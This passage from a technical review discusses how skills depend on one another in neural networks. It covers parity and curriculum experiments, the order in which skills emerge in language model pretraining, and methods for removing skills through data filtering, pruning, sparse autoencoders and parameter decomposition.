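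The partial order of skills can change with the mix of training data. The same tasks produced a deep order with some mixes and a flat one with others, so a developer who filters the data may change which skills depend on which.

If someone later removes the parent skill, a child skill that the network built on it should also fail, while one learned directly should survive. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) provides some evidence from models that learn a task from examples in their input. Models that saw examples of the subtasks first encoded the intermediate values, and they failed when those examples did not match the combined task. Models that saw only the combined task did not necessarily represent those values. Learning order alone can't show whether a network built the child on the parent, and Minniti and colleagues do not claim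 that their networks reuse the parent's computation.

### Dominoes

Liu and colleagues study what they call the domino effect, in which a network starts to make fast progress on one skill just as it finishes another. Their experiment with a common parity task and one ten times rarer, where the rare task took only twice as long, is one example. To explain it they treat a network's capacity to change as a limited resource that skills share out in proportion to their gradients. If $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network still lacks, running from 1 down to 0, then

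$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0},$$

where $N_0$ stands for the part of the resource that goes to waste.

Now suppose that no resource is wasted and that each skill is far more common than the next. At the start, the sum in the denominator nearly equals $p_1u_1$, so the most common skill takes nearly all of the resource and improves at a constant speed while the others barely improve. Once the network has learned it, $u_1$ is zero and the resource goes to the second skill. Each skill takes the same time $t_0$ to learn, so the network finishes learning the $n$th at time $n\,t_0$.

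The frontier after $S$ steps is then $S/t_0$ and the loss gap falls as $S^{-\alpha}$, so steps and parameters have the same exponent. At $\alpha = 0.4$ this raises the prediction from 0.29 to 0.4, closer to the 0.45 measured in the 2023 parity experiment. Liu and colleagues ran the same problem with several settings of the Adam optimizer, and the settings that worked best gave exponents between the two predictions. They don't claim the domino picture is complete, and it relies on frequencies that fall much more steeply than a power law.

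If learning time is proportional to rank, as in the domino picture, a filter that removes 99 per cent of a skill's samples delays the skill by a factor of 27 in training steps at $\alpha = 0.4$, rather than 100.

Dependence between skills can produce the same pattern as competition. Liu and colleagues trained a network to answer three questions about a string of 32 bits: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the four-bit parity right after it had mastered the two-bit ones. It could have been combining the two answers, or the four-bit parity could have come later only because such parities have a weak gradient at first. To tell which, they replaced the third question with the parity of four unrelated bits. The network took much longer to learn this parity, so the two-bit parities must have helped it learn the original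 one.

Skills may be learned one after another because they compete for a resource or because later skills depend on earlier ones, and the two causes predict opposite side effects of removing a skill. If the skills only compete, leaving out the first frees the resource and the next is learned sooner. If the next skill depends on the first, it is learned later or not at all. A loss curve in which the loss on each skill falls in turn is compatible with both causes, and only an experiment like the swap in the third question can distinguish them.

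Liu and colleagues model dependence by multiplying a skill's rate of learning by a factor that stays small until the network has learned the skill's prerequisites. In one simulation with a chain of three skills, the first was the rarest and the last the most common, but the network still learned them in the order of the chain. A prerequisite can be rarer than the skills that depend on it because frequency in the simulation means how often a skill's own task comes up, and doesn't include the skill's use in harder tasks.

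### A composite task that networks learn only with its parts

In all the parity tasks above, the networks could learn the child on its own, given time. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues found a case where this was practically impossible. They used a version of multitask sparse parity in which several control bits can be on at once. The answer is the parity of a subtask's four bits if only its control bit is on, and the parity of all 16 bits from the four subtasks if all four control bits are on. They call the single subtasks atomic and the combined one composite.

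The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and were trained on up to 2 billion samples. When the four atomic subtasks and the composite each made up a fifth of the training data, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite, most of them in fewer than 200 million samples. None learned it when trained on the composite alone.

Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict their parity, so the gradient gives the network almost no guidance until it has found all of them. The string has 64 task bits, which allows about 635,000 possible sets of four relevant bits and about $5\times10^{14}$ possible sets of 16. The examples contain enough information to identify the 16 bits, since simple algebra can do it with fewer than a hundred of them. The atomic subtasks let the network find the solution in stages. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it computes the four 4-bit parities in its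 first hidden layer and the parity of those four results in its second.

Results from networks with only one hidden layer partly support this explanation. These networks have no second layer to combine the results, and 19 of 40 learned the composite, much more slowly. But they still did better than deeper networks trained on the composite alone, so training on the parts must also help in some way that doesn't involve a later layer combining the results of an earlier one.

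Parity is close to a worst case. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses models that learn multi-step reasoning from a reward for the final answer. On parity, learning may take time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem. But when partly correct reasoning raises the chance of a reward, the time grows at most with the square of the number of steps. In experiments on a small parity task in *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), training without a curriculum took about a million samples, while training that built up in stages took no more than 200.

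Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that a company can train a self-driving car without a broad collection of text. The result does show that one skill can be a strict prerequisite for another in practice, and that the data that teaches a skill may be about something else. Most real skills probably lie between the 16-bit parity and the two-level tasks that networks learned directly.

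### Three skills worked through

An invented example shows how the earlier rules for removing and adding skills change when skills depend on one another. Multiplication builds on addition, and compound interest builds on multiplication. One sample in 100 exercises addition directly, one in 1,000 multiplication and one in 10,000 compound interest. The network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a skill, or 20,000 if it hasn't learned the one below it. Dividing the number of examples by the skill's frequency gives the learning time in training samples. The table shows when the network learns each skill, in millions of samples, after a filter has removed all samples of one of them.

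| Samples removed | Addition | Multiplication | Compound interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Addition | never | 20 | 30 |
| Multiplication | 0.1 | never | 200 |
| Compound interest | 0.1 | 1.1 | never |

Removing addition slows the learning of both skills that depend on it. If training stops at 25 million samples, the network never learns compound interest, although the filter removed none of its samples. This would barely show in the average loss, because the missing addition adds a hundredth of $\Delta$ and the missing compound interest only a ten-thousandth. Removing compound interest, the leaf, adds the same ten-thousandth and doesn't affect the other two skills.

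The penalty of 20 is arbitrary, and the results are sensitive to it. If a missing parent only doubled the number of examples needed, removing multiplication would delay learning compound interest from 11.1 million samples to 20 million. With a penalty as large as the one for 16-bit parity, the network would never learn compound interest.

A skill that no other skill depends on is as easy to add back as to remove. A network that already has addition and multiplication needs only 1,000 examples to learn compound interest. If the filter has also removed multiplication, the network needs 20,000 examples of compound interest, or only 2,000 examples in total if someone teaches it multiplication first. Removing a prerequisite skill therefore protects well only against someone who doesn't know which skill is missing or has no examples of it.

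Marosi and Antal found something similar in chess models that had never trained on replies to check. When they restored this part of the training signal, the models reached a set level with at most 0.10 to 0.78 per cent of the tokens that a new model needed. The share was 3.1 to 7.5 per cent counting the 50 steps of ordinary training used to restart the optimizer. Over the first million tokens, a 64-million-parameter model mostly learned to stop playing moves that ignore the check. Its ranking of the legal replies didn't change, which suggests that it could already tell good replies from bad ones.

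Marosi and Antal tested whether trained networks simply learn anything faster than new ones. They made up a rule with the same statistics as the real one but with the moves relabelled arbitrarily. The two rules were equally hard for new models to learn, but trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the arbitrary rule as for the real one. Much of the saving therefore came from knowledge relevant to this particular skill.

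Even so, the missing skill was made up of narrower skills, each of which needed its own examples. Marosi and Antal took a small model trained on chess games without checks and gave it about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The share of its predictions that were legal rose from 57 to 90 per cent for knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 per cent in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

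Deleted facts can also be easy to recover. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues that a model may still infer a deleted fact from related facts that remain. It proposes mapping the supporting facts and removing a small set of them that separates the target from the rest. In the terms used here, removing a leaf lastingly means removing some of its parents, which also harms whatever else those parents support.

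Adding a skill early runs into the same structure from the other side. When skills are independent, raising a skill's share of the data a hundredfold lets the network learn it from a hundredth as much data. For compound interest, the gain is only about ninefold, from 11.1 million samples to 1.2 million, because the network has to wait for multiplication. If the developer can spare 30 per cent of the training data, there are three ways to use it:

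- With all of it on compound interest, the network learns the skill directly after about 67,000 samples.
- With 10 per cent on each of the three skills, it takes 30,000.
- With the full 30 per cent on each skill in turn, starting with addition, it takes 10,000.

The first option, the child-first route, works if the developer has enough examples and the penalty is moderate, but it uses 20,000 examples of the advanced skill, compared with 1,000 for the staged route.

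### Prerequisites that nobody would list

A developer can use these rules only after working out which skills are the parents, which isn't obvious even for addition. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits each. People start with the units, because each column may pass a carry to the column on its left. The networks learned the digits of the answer from highest to lowest, even when the training examples gave the answer with the units first.

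Zhao and colleagues then made the thousands digit unlearnable by replacing it with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on most of the lower digits was still near chance after hundreds of thousands of steps. Because the random digits could have made training noisy, they also trained on correct answers with the thousands digit left out of the loss. The error on the other three digits stayed at about 90 per cent, the rate for guessing. In these networks, learning the lower digits therefore depended on learning the thousands digit, the reverse of the dependence in arithmetic.

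Their explanation is that a network first learns the simple correlations in the data. The units digit of one number doesn't by itself help predict the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers make every result equally likely. The leading digit does help, since a number in the nine hundreds makes a large total more likely. Once the network can predict the higher digits, it has some information about the carry from the column below, and given that carry, the lower digits of the inputs correlate with those of the answer. The networks' predictions came to reflect these correlations in the expected order, although Zhao and colleagues did not show how the networks represent the carry internally.

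A list of prerequisites based on the logic of a subject could therefore be wrong, or even backwards. Someone who filtered out the training data for what looked like an advanced skill, expecting no other skill to depend on it, might find that the network also failed to learn the basics.

### Widely used mechanisms that arrive late

If frequency alone set the order, the last quanta a network learned would also be the cheapest to remove, because they would be the rarest. Michaud has raised a case that breaks this link, that of mechanisms which are widely used but hard to learn. The $\kappa/p$ rule shows how much they could cost. Since the arrival time $T$ is proportional to $\kappa/p$, the frequency of a quantum that arrives at time $T$ is proportional to $\kappa/T$, and the loss from removing it is

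$$\Delta\,p \;\propto\; \Delta\,\frac{\kappa}{T}.$$

Among quanta that a network learns at the same time, removing the hardest raises the loss most. With the frontier at 1,000, an ordinary quantum that the network has just learned helps on one sample in 49,000. A quantum learned at the same time but a hundred times harder helps on one in 490, and removing it raises the loss about four times as much as removing the hundredth most common quantum. The shared parity in the previous experiments is a small example, because it served eight tasks but the network learned it long after their private bits.

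In language models, the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, is a plausible candidate for a skill that must be learned before others. It needs two parts in successive layers, one that marks each token with the token before it and one that uses those marks to find the earlier occurrence. Induction heads are useful for almost any kind of text, and Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that they emerge at the same time as a jump in a model's ability to learn from its context.

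Filtering one subject out of the training data won't prevent the model from learning such a mechanism, just as it won't for any quantum that many tasks share. Stopping training before the model learns the mechanism would work, but the model would then also lack every rarer skill it would have learned later.

When a model learns a mechanism late, the skills that depend on it can also arrive later than their frequency predicts. Suppose a skill needs 1,000 examples and one sample in 1,000 uses it. Based on frequency alone, the model should learn the skill after a million samples. If it learns the mechanism only after 49 million, it learns the skill at about 50 million. Other common skills that depend on the mechanism would appear at nearly the same time, and removing the mechanism could remove them all.

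## Prerequisite order in language model pretraining

In the parity experiments, the order in which a network learned two skills didn't show whether the later one depended on the earlier one. The same caution applies to language models, whose training text wasn't designed to build one skill on another. A developer who plans to remove a skill needs to know how its absence would affect the skills learned later.

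### The order in which tasks emerge

*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, from April 2026, tests its implicit curriculum hypothesis, the idea that skills emerge in a compositional order that is much the same in every model. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints in the first trillion tokens of training (300 billion for Pythia). A task counts as emerged at the first checkpoint where the model gets more than 80 per cent of the answers exactly right.

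The models learned copying first, then simple string operations. Next they learned to extract facts from a passage and work out whom a pronoun refers to, then logic and simple world knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning last. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned skills averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

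In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, which the researchers call a weak inversion, and in 3 it emerged before both, a strong inversion. The strict form of the hypothesis allows no inversions, so it failed in 29 per cent of cases. All three strong inversions involve giving the first letter of something. This may be because the example for the stand-alone task requires the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites require the first letter of a single word, though the researchers don't discuss this explanation.

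### How order can arise without dependence

Much of this pattern would appear even if no skill helped a model to learn any other. If a model makes independent mistakes on the two steps of a composite, its accuracy on the composite is the product of its accuracies on the steps. With both steps at 85 per cent, the composite is at 72 per cent, below the 80 per cent threshold for emergence. It reaches that threshold only when each step is at about 89 per cent. The composite would therefore emerge later because it requires both steps to be correct, whether or not learning the steps helped the model to learn it.

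The counting rules also favour agreement with the hypothesis. A composite that emerges at the same checkpoint as its components counts as being in order. When the researchers rank the tasks, they put every task that a model never learned into one final group, and most chains that involve spelling a word backwards stayed near zero accuracy throughout. If the count of 76 also treats unlearned tasks as tied, these chains count as support for the hypothesis without testing it. The researchers describe the prerequisites as a "design-level" structure that they gave the tasks, and do not claim that the models' internal computations depend on one another in the same way.

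The agreement between models also depends on how one defines emergence. The table gives rank correlations over 36 pairs of models.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

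The researchers suspect that the relative measures are at fault, since a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. That is a fair objection, but the fixed thresholds will put a list of tasks that runs from copying to multi-step arithmetic in roughly the same order for every model, because easy tasks pass 80 per cent early and hard ones late or never. The models are similar in which tasks are hard for them, but they differ much more in when they make most of their progress on each task, and a theory of prerequisites depends on that timing.

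A further result suggests that composites need something besides their parts. For each task, the researchers extracted a function vector, a pattern of internal activity that the model shows while it does the task correctly. They then predicted a composite's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors, without using the composite's own scores. The predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. When they predicted from the simple tasks alone, the average error rose from about 0.11 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composites therefore resemble one another in ways that their components don't account for, and the ability to chain two operations may itself be a quantum they share.

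### The same order from different data

The two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, are the same size but were trained on different data, one on mostly natural language and the other on a mixture heavy in code. Their orders had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.72 between the smallest and largest OLMo-2 models. In this comparison, a 13-fold difference in size changed the order more than the difference in data did.

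Changing the training data can change the order. Any large mixture of web text and code contains plenty of copying, plurals and capital letters, though its makers might double or halve a skill's share without intending to. If difficulty and frequency differ between skills by factors of hundreds, the $\kappa/p$ rule implies that a change that small swaps only skills that are close together in the order. A filter that removes 99 per cent of a skill's examples changes its frequency a hundredfold, which could move the skill much further. Minniti and colleagues reversed the order of their toy tasks with a change of less than fivefold. There is also some evidence from a 3-million-parameter language model, in which Wang and Murfet sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads by reweighting chosen tokens (cited in Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*).

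### Measuring dependence by the data it saves

An earlier approach measured how much one skill helps with another. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, define a skill broadly, as any behaviour that improves when a model trains on the data associated with it. They then draw a graph of skills. Let $n_j$ be the number of examples a model needs to reach a set loss on skill $j$ when it trains on $j$ alone, and $n_{ij}$ the total it needs when it trains on an equal mix of $i$ and $j$. The graph has an edge from $i$ to $j$ if

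$$n_{ij} \le n_j .$$

Only half of the mix is about $j$, so an edge means that the data on $i$ at least halves the number of examples of $j$ the model needs. Skill $i$ could help quite a lot without there being an edge.

In practice, Chen and colleagues fix a training budget and compare the losses at the end. That takes one run for each skill and one for each pair, or 276 runs for 23 skills. In their faster method, they train on each skill alone for a short time and draw an edge from it to any other skill whose loss falls. This takes only 23 runs, but it can't show whether training on skill $i$ teaches something that $j$ requires or just improves the model in general.

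They found several cases where a model learned a skill better from a mixture of skills than from that skill's data alone. In a logic puzzle where each variable is defined by an earlier one, a 125-million-parameter model learned to evaluate the third variable in 35.9 per cent fewer steps when it also practised the first two. For writing questions in Spanish, adding English question writing and question answering in both languages gave a 4.1 per cent lower loss than training on Spanish question writing alone, with a quarter of the Spanish question-writing data. In three-digit addition, the model learned the units digit in 32 per cent fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, even though the units digit doesn't depend on the tens digit. This resembles the reversed digit order that Zhao and colleagues found.

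The graph depends heavily on how the data is split. When Chen and colleagues split one instruction dataset by type of instruction, they found 97.4 per cent of all possible edges. Splitting a collection of legal texts by source gave 3.9 per cent, and splitting another instruction dataset by task category gave 42.7 per cent. In the first case, the skills in nearly every pair help each other, but two skills can't both be prerequisites for each other. An edge is therefore evidence that some data is useful for learning a skill, though the skill might still be learnable without it. The models had also already been pretrained, so they may have learned the real prerequisites before the measurements.

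The purpose of the graph was to choose training data. The Skill-it method starts with a mixture and updates the share $w_i$ of each skill after every round:

$$w_i \;\propto\; w_i \exp\Big(\eta \sum_j A_{ij} L_j\Big),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge from $i$ to $j$, $L_j$ is the current loss on $j$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. A skill gets more data if it helps with others that the model still does badly. When Chen and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model, a billion tokens in proportions from a one-off version of this method gave higher benchmark accuracy than three billion drawn evenly from the sources.

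Later tests were less favourable to Skill-it. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), which has the same first author, trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources such as scientific papers, books and code. Skill-it beat an even mixture on five and lost on the sixth, a mix of code and web text. No existing method won on all six. The interaction strengths that each method assumes often differed from those fitted to real training runs. The paper's own method, which estimates the strengths again in every round, beat the even mixture all six times, but by an average of only 0.27 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss), from baselines of 17 to 47. A graph measured once, before training, is evidently a rough guide, as one would expect if the difficulty of a skill depends on what the model already knows.

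Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*, extended the idea to more than 1,300 abilities from preschool and primary-school curricula. A language model guessed the prerequisites, which nobody measured, and some are wrong, including one that makes an English skill a prerequisite for a science skill taught a year earlier. They generated 23.4 billion tokens of synthetic text in five stages and trained a 135-million-parameter model on it in different orders. Models that saw only one stage still did well on others, which suggests that the earlier stages weren't strictly necessary, but the stages overlap a lot. Training on the stages in sequence gave the best scores on later stages but made the model forget some of the earlier material. At each of two early stages, the skill it forgot most was among those that were prerequisites for the fewest other skills. Perhaps practice on advanced skills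 helps a model retain their prerequisites, though two cases are very little evidence.

### Withholding one skill

An experiment could test whether a composite skill depends on a component skill or is just learned after it. It would train one model normally, a second without the signal for the component, and a third with the same amount of signal removed at random, because any loss of data might slow learning. All three would keep the composite's own examples, since a model that has never seen an "-ing" form can't turn "run" into "RUNNING", and showing this would only confirm the definition of the task. If the second model learns the composite as early as the first, the component merely came first in normal training. Any delay beyond the third model's would measure the effect of the missing prerequisite.

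No published study seems to have done this with the 91 tasks. Michaud and colleagues did it on a small scale when they trained networks on the 16-bit parity without its parts. The closest experiment in real pretraining concerns induction heads, the copying mechanism that seemed to be a prerequisite for many other abilities. Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, but left out of the loss any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. The model still read these tokens, 31.7 per cent of the total, as input.

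At the end of training, the model was 66 per cent less accurate than a normal model at continuing a repeated random sequence. Its overall loss was also much higher, as one would expect for a mechanism with so many uses. After 5,000 steps the loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the normal model and 2.70 for a control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The control copied as well as the normal model.

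Şahin and colleagues then tested learning from context on 34 tasks where copying doesn't give the answer. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should continue with "Cairo". Both models started to learn these tasks at about the same time. Final accuracy was 19.5 per cent without the copying signal and 20.6 per cent with it. When the researchers excluded prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the model without the signal scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1 per cent, so the normal model had apparently got some of its score by copying.

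The two abilities appear together in normal training, but the second doesn't need the first at full strength. Some copying survived, and a little may be enough for the second ability to develop. A stricter version of the experiment makes that less likely. It masked 52.5 per cent of tokens and cut copying accuracy by 89 per cent, and the model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly, again with the answers excluded. However, accuracy was low for all the models, and the main results come from a single model size, with one check at 2.8 billion parameters. Şahin and colleagues also point to a 2024 study with a different outcome. In models that fill in missing words, a pattern of attention to syntax emerged suddenly and was necessary for learning grammar later.

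Dependence is stronger in a study of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers adapt a model to particular tasks. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented biographies and wrote questions that require combining a fact stored in the model's weights with a fact given in the prompt. They first trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions that needed only a stored fact, questions that needed only a given fact, or both kinds. Every version then had the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions, with rewards for correct final answers. Accuracy nearly doubled in the version that had practised both skills, but the gains didn't generalise well in versions missing either one. Versions that had instead practised on a small sample of combined questions started at about the same accuracy as the one with both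 skills and gained almost nothing.

Having both skills wasn't enough. Before the reinforcement learning, the model with both answered only 35 per cent of combined questions of a familiar type. Training directly on combined questions gave 90 per cent on familiar types but 18 per cent on questions with a relationship that hadn't come up in training. Cheng and colleagues call the two skills a strict prerequisite, which slightly overstates their result. A pretrained model can already recall facts and read a passage, so they withheld only practice in these skills. They did show that this practice determines how much a fixed amount of further training achieves. Training on as few as 50 combined questions noticeably improved the model with both skills.

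*Primitives and Paths* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained models on single functions $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning could then help the models acquire the combination. So if a developer filters out only the worked examples of a composite ability and leaves its parts in the data, ordinary post-training may still produce the ability.

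## Removing a skill from a trained network

A developer who notices an unwanted skill only after training has to remove it from the weights, because it is too late to filter the data. Deleting quantum $k$ without affecting the others would raise the mean loss by $\Delta p_k$, but the quantization model doesn't show how to do this. It defines a quantum by what the network can do on certain samples, and its only assumption about the inside of the network is that each quantum takes up $C$ parameters. That is enough to count how many quanta fit, but not to tell which parameters hold them. Of two networks with the same frontier, one might store a quantum in a few neurons while the other spreads it over every layer. Calculations below that cite no source are new.

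### Why a skill may have no place of its own

A neuron in a language model sits in one of the feed-forward layers. It takes a weighted sum of the layer's input and, depending on the result, adds more or less of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that all later layers read. Around 2020, interpretability researchers described many neurons that respond to unrelated things, which they called polysemantic neurons. A skill in such a network has a distributed representation, meaning that it is a pattern across many neurons that each take part in other patterns too. A developer therefore can't remove just that skill by deleting its neurons.

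The most influential explanation is superposition, the overlap between features that Liu's scaling theory also assumes. Elhage and colleagues studied it in small networks in 2022. Two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with A along the first neuron's axis. When only A is active, reading along A's arrow gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero changes to 0. This works as long as two features rarely occur together.

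A developer can't remove only B by deleting a neuron. Deleting the first neuron erases A and leaves B and C at three quarters of their strength. Deleting the second leaves A whole but makes B and C weak and impossible to tell apart. Erasing B's own direction does remove B, but A and C each lose a quarter of their strength. In a large network this loss is almost zero, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64, and erasing one reduces the other's strength by about 1/4,096. So superposition is mostly a problem for developers who delete neurons, and much less of one for a developer who knows the exact direction of every feature involved in a skill.

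### Pruning a toy network down to one skill

The second half of *On the creation of narrow AI*, the source of the 16-bit parity experiment, covers pruning, the deletion of parts of a trained network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of parity tasks. Each family had three subtasks on three bits each and a composite task, the parity of all nine bits. They then tried to prune away the second family's composite task while keeping the first's.

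1. Delete each neuron in turn, with its incoming and outgoing weights, and record how much the loss changes on 2,000 samples of the composite to be kept.
2. Put the neuron back and, once all have a score, delete them for good in order from the smallest change to the largest.
3. Train for 1,000 more steps. That is too short to learn a composite from nothing, so if accuracy returns, part of the mechanism must have survived.

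Accuracy on the kept composite fell quickly as Michaud and colleagues pruned neurons, though the extra training could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. When they pruned as far as they could without permanently losing the kept composite, they could often still recover some performance on the other one. Pruning removed the other composite robustly in some networks but not in others, even though the networks differed only in size and random starting parameters.

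The two families share no bits, so they are about as independent as tasks can be, yet some neurons in the networks mattered for most of the subtasks in both. A developer therefore can't count on independent tasks being handled by separate parts that can be cut out of the network.

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks for 10,000 more steps on the kept composite alone, with an added penalty known as the group lasso:

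$$L + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ holds all the weights of one neuron. This penalty pulls a neuron's weights toward zero with the same force however small they are, whereas an ordinary penalty on squared weights weakens as the weights shrink. It therefore drives the weights of unneeded neurons to zero and concentrates the useful computation in fewer neurons. Afterwards the networks tolerated heavier pruning, and no level of pruning recovered the second composite.

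That is the cleanest removal in the paper, but the extra training protects only the skill it exercises, and everything else decays. Most developers want to remove one skill from a general model and keep the rest, so they would need to exercise all the others at the same time. The skill also counts as removed only for someone with little time to retrain the network. A person with plenty of examples of the single subtasks could presumably teach it the composite again from the beginning, as in the 16-bit experiments.

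### Narrowing a language model to Python

In a more realistic version of the experiment, Michaud and colleagues tried to narrow Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, to predicting Python code. Deleting each neuron in turn to measure its effect would have taken too much computation, so they estimated the effects from the gradient. The logarithms of the estimated and real effects correlated well for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all for residual stream dimensions (0.05), which they also pruned.

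The loss on Python rose steeply after pruning, but further training on Python brought it down again. One model, with half its neurons and a fifth of its residual stream dimensions removed, returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats after 5,365 steps. A model with the same amount removed at random had a loss of 1.301 at that point. Removing the least relevant parts instead of random ones gave an initial advantage, which disappeared during the recovery training.

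Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none that they could find with their scores. That qualification is needed because the scores for the residual stream were close to useless, so pruning at random was bound to do about as well there, and because a long recovery run may rebuild whatever was removed. They also say that a more sophisticated pruning method might work better.

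For a given model size and amount of Python text, pruning still produced a small Python model with a lower loss than training one from scratch. It also beat distillation, which trains a new small model to match the output probabilities of a larger one (here Llama-3.1-8B). The researchers call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model size. When the task was to classify only even handwritten digits, pruning could consistently reach 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, and the other methods could not. The quantization model would predict this sort of advantage, since a pruned model starts with many of the quanta that a new one has to learn from examples.

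Nobody knows what the pruned language model lost, because Michaud and colleagues tested it only on Python, which they list as a limitation. It may still have been able to summarise a novel, or to relearn how in a few steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about transferring a skill into a smaller model, but it gives no evidence about removing the other skills.

### Features, weight components and quanta

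If neurons are the wrong units, sparse autoencoders may provide better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Ideally, each entry in the list, called a latent, represents one feature. Bricken and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that most of the resulting features were spread over many neurons.

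A list of a network's features is not a list of its quanta, because the two differ in kind. A feature is something the network represents, such as the fact that a text is in French. A quantum is an ability that lowers the loss, and it may involve several features and the rules for combining them. An induction head, for instance, carries out a procedure that is hard to express as a feature.

The number of features also depends on the chosen length of the list, because a single feature often splits into several narrower ones when researchers train an autoencoder to produce a longer list for the same network. Gradient clustering had the same flaw. Some features also aren't single directions. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models place the days of the week on a circle, which an autoencoder can cover only by using several latents.

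How bad this gets depends on the frequencies. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adapted Brill's model of how a learner divides its capacity. Suppose that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that spending $n_i$ latents on it reduces its error as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is small for features with many dimensions. The best division of latents is then

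$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If it is smaller, a few common curved features take up most of the latents, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a million latents would cover only about 17,000 features. It is unsettled which case applies to real autoencoders. In the second case, the number of latents would be a very poor measure of how many separate things a network has learned.

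Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations, which is closer to what the quantization model needs. In early 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed writing the network's parameters as a sum of components, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$, trained so that each is as simple as possible and as few as possible matter for any one input. Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a version that is easier to scale. It splits each weight matrix into the simplest possible pieces and trains a small function to estimate how much each piece matters for a given input. It checks these estimates by shrinking the pieces estimated to be irrelevant by random amounts, which should leave the output unchanged.

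A component of this kind has several properties of a quantum. It is needed on only some samples, the share of samples that need it gives its use frequency, and a developer could remove it by subtraction. If someone extracted a full set of components from a language model, plotting their use frequencies by rank would test QH3 directly. The two 2025 studies used toy models whose correct decomposition the researchers knew, so their results don't show whether language models have components that match skills a developer would want to remove.

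### What readable neurons would change

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for polysemanticity. He now attributes that evidence to weak tools and to flaws in one old image model. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, and another 7 per cent have two related functions. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single function.

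His account of how neurons grow is as relevant to the quanta as the percentages are. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When he trained improved versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small models had coarser versions of the large models' concepts rather than lacking some of them. For example, a small model had a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several. If language models behave the same way, that would support Liu's view that a small model has a poor version of every skill.

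In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on every pass through a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Short written descriptions of neurons were enough to distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

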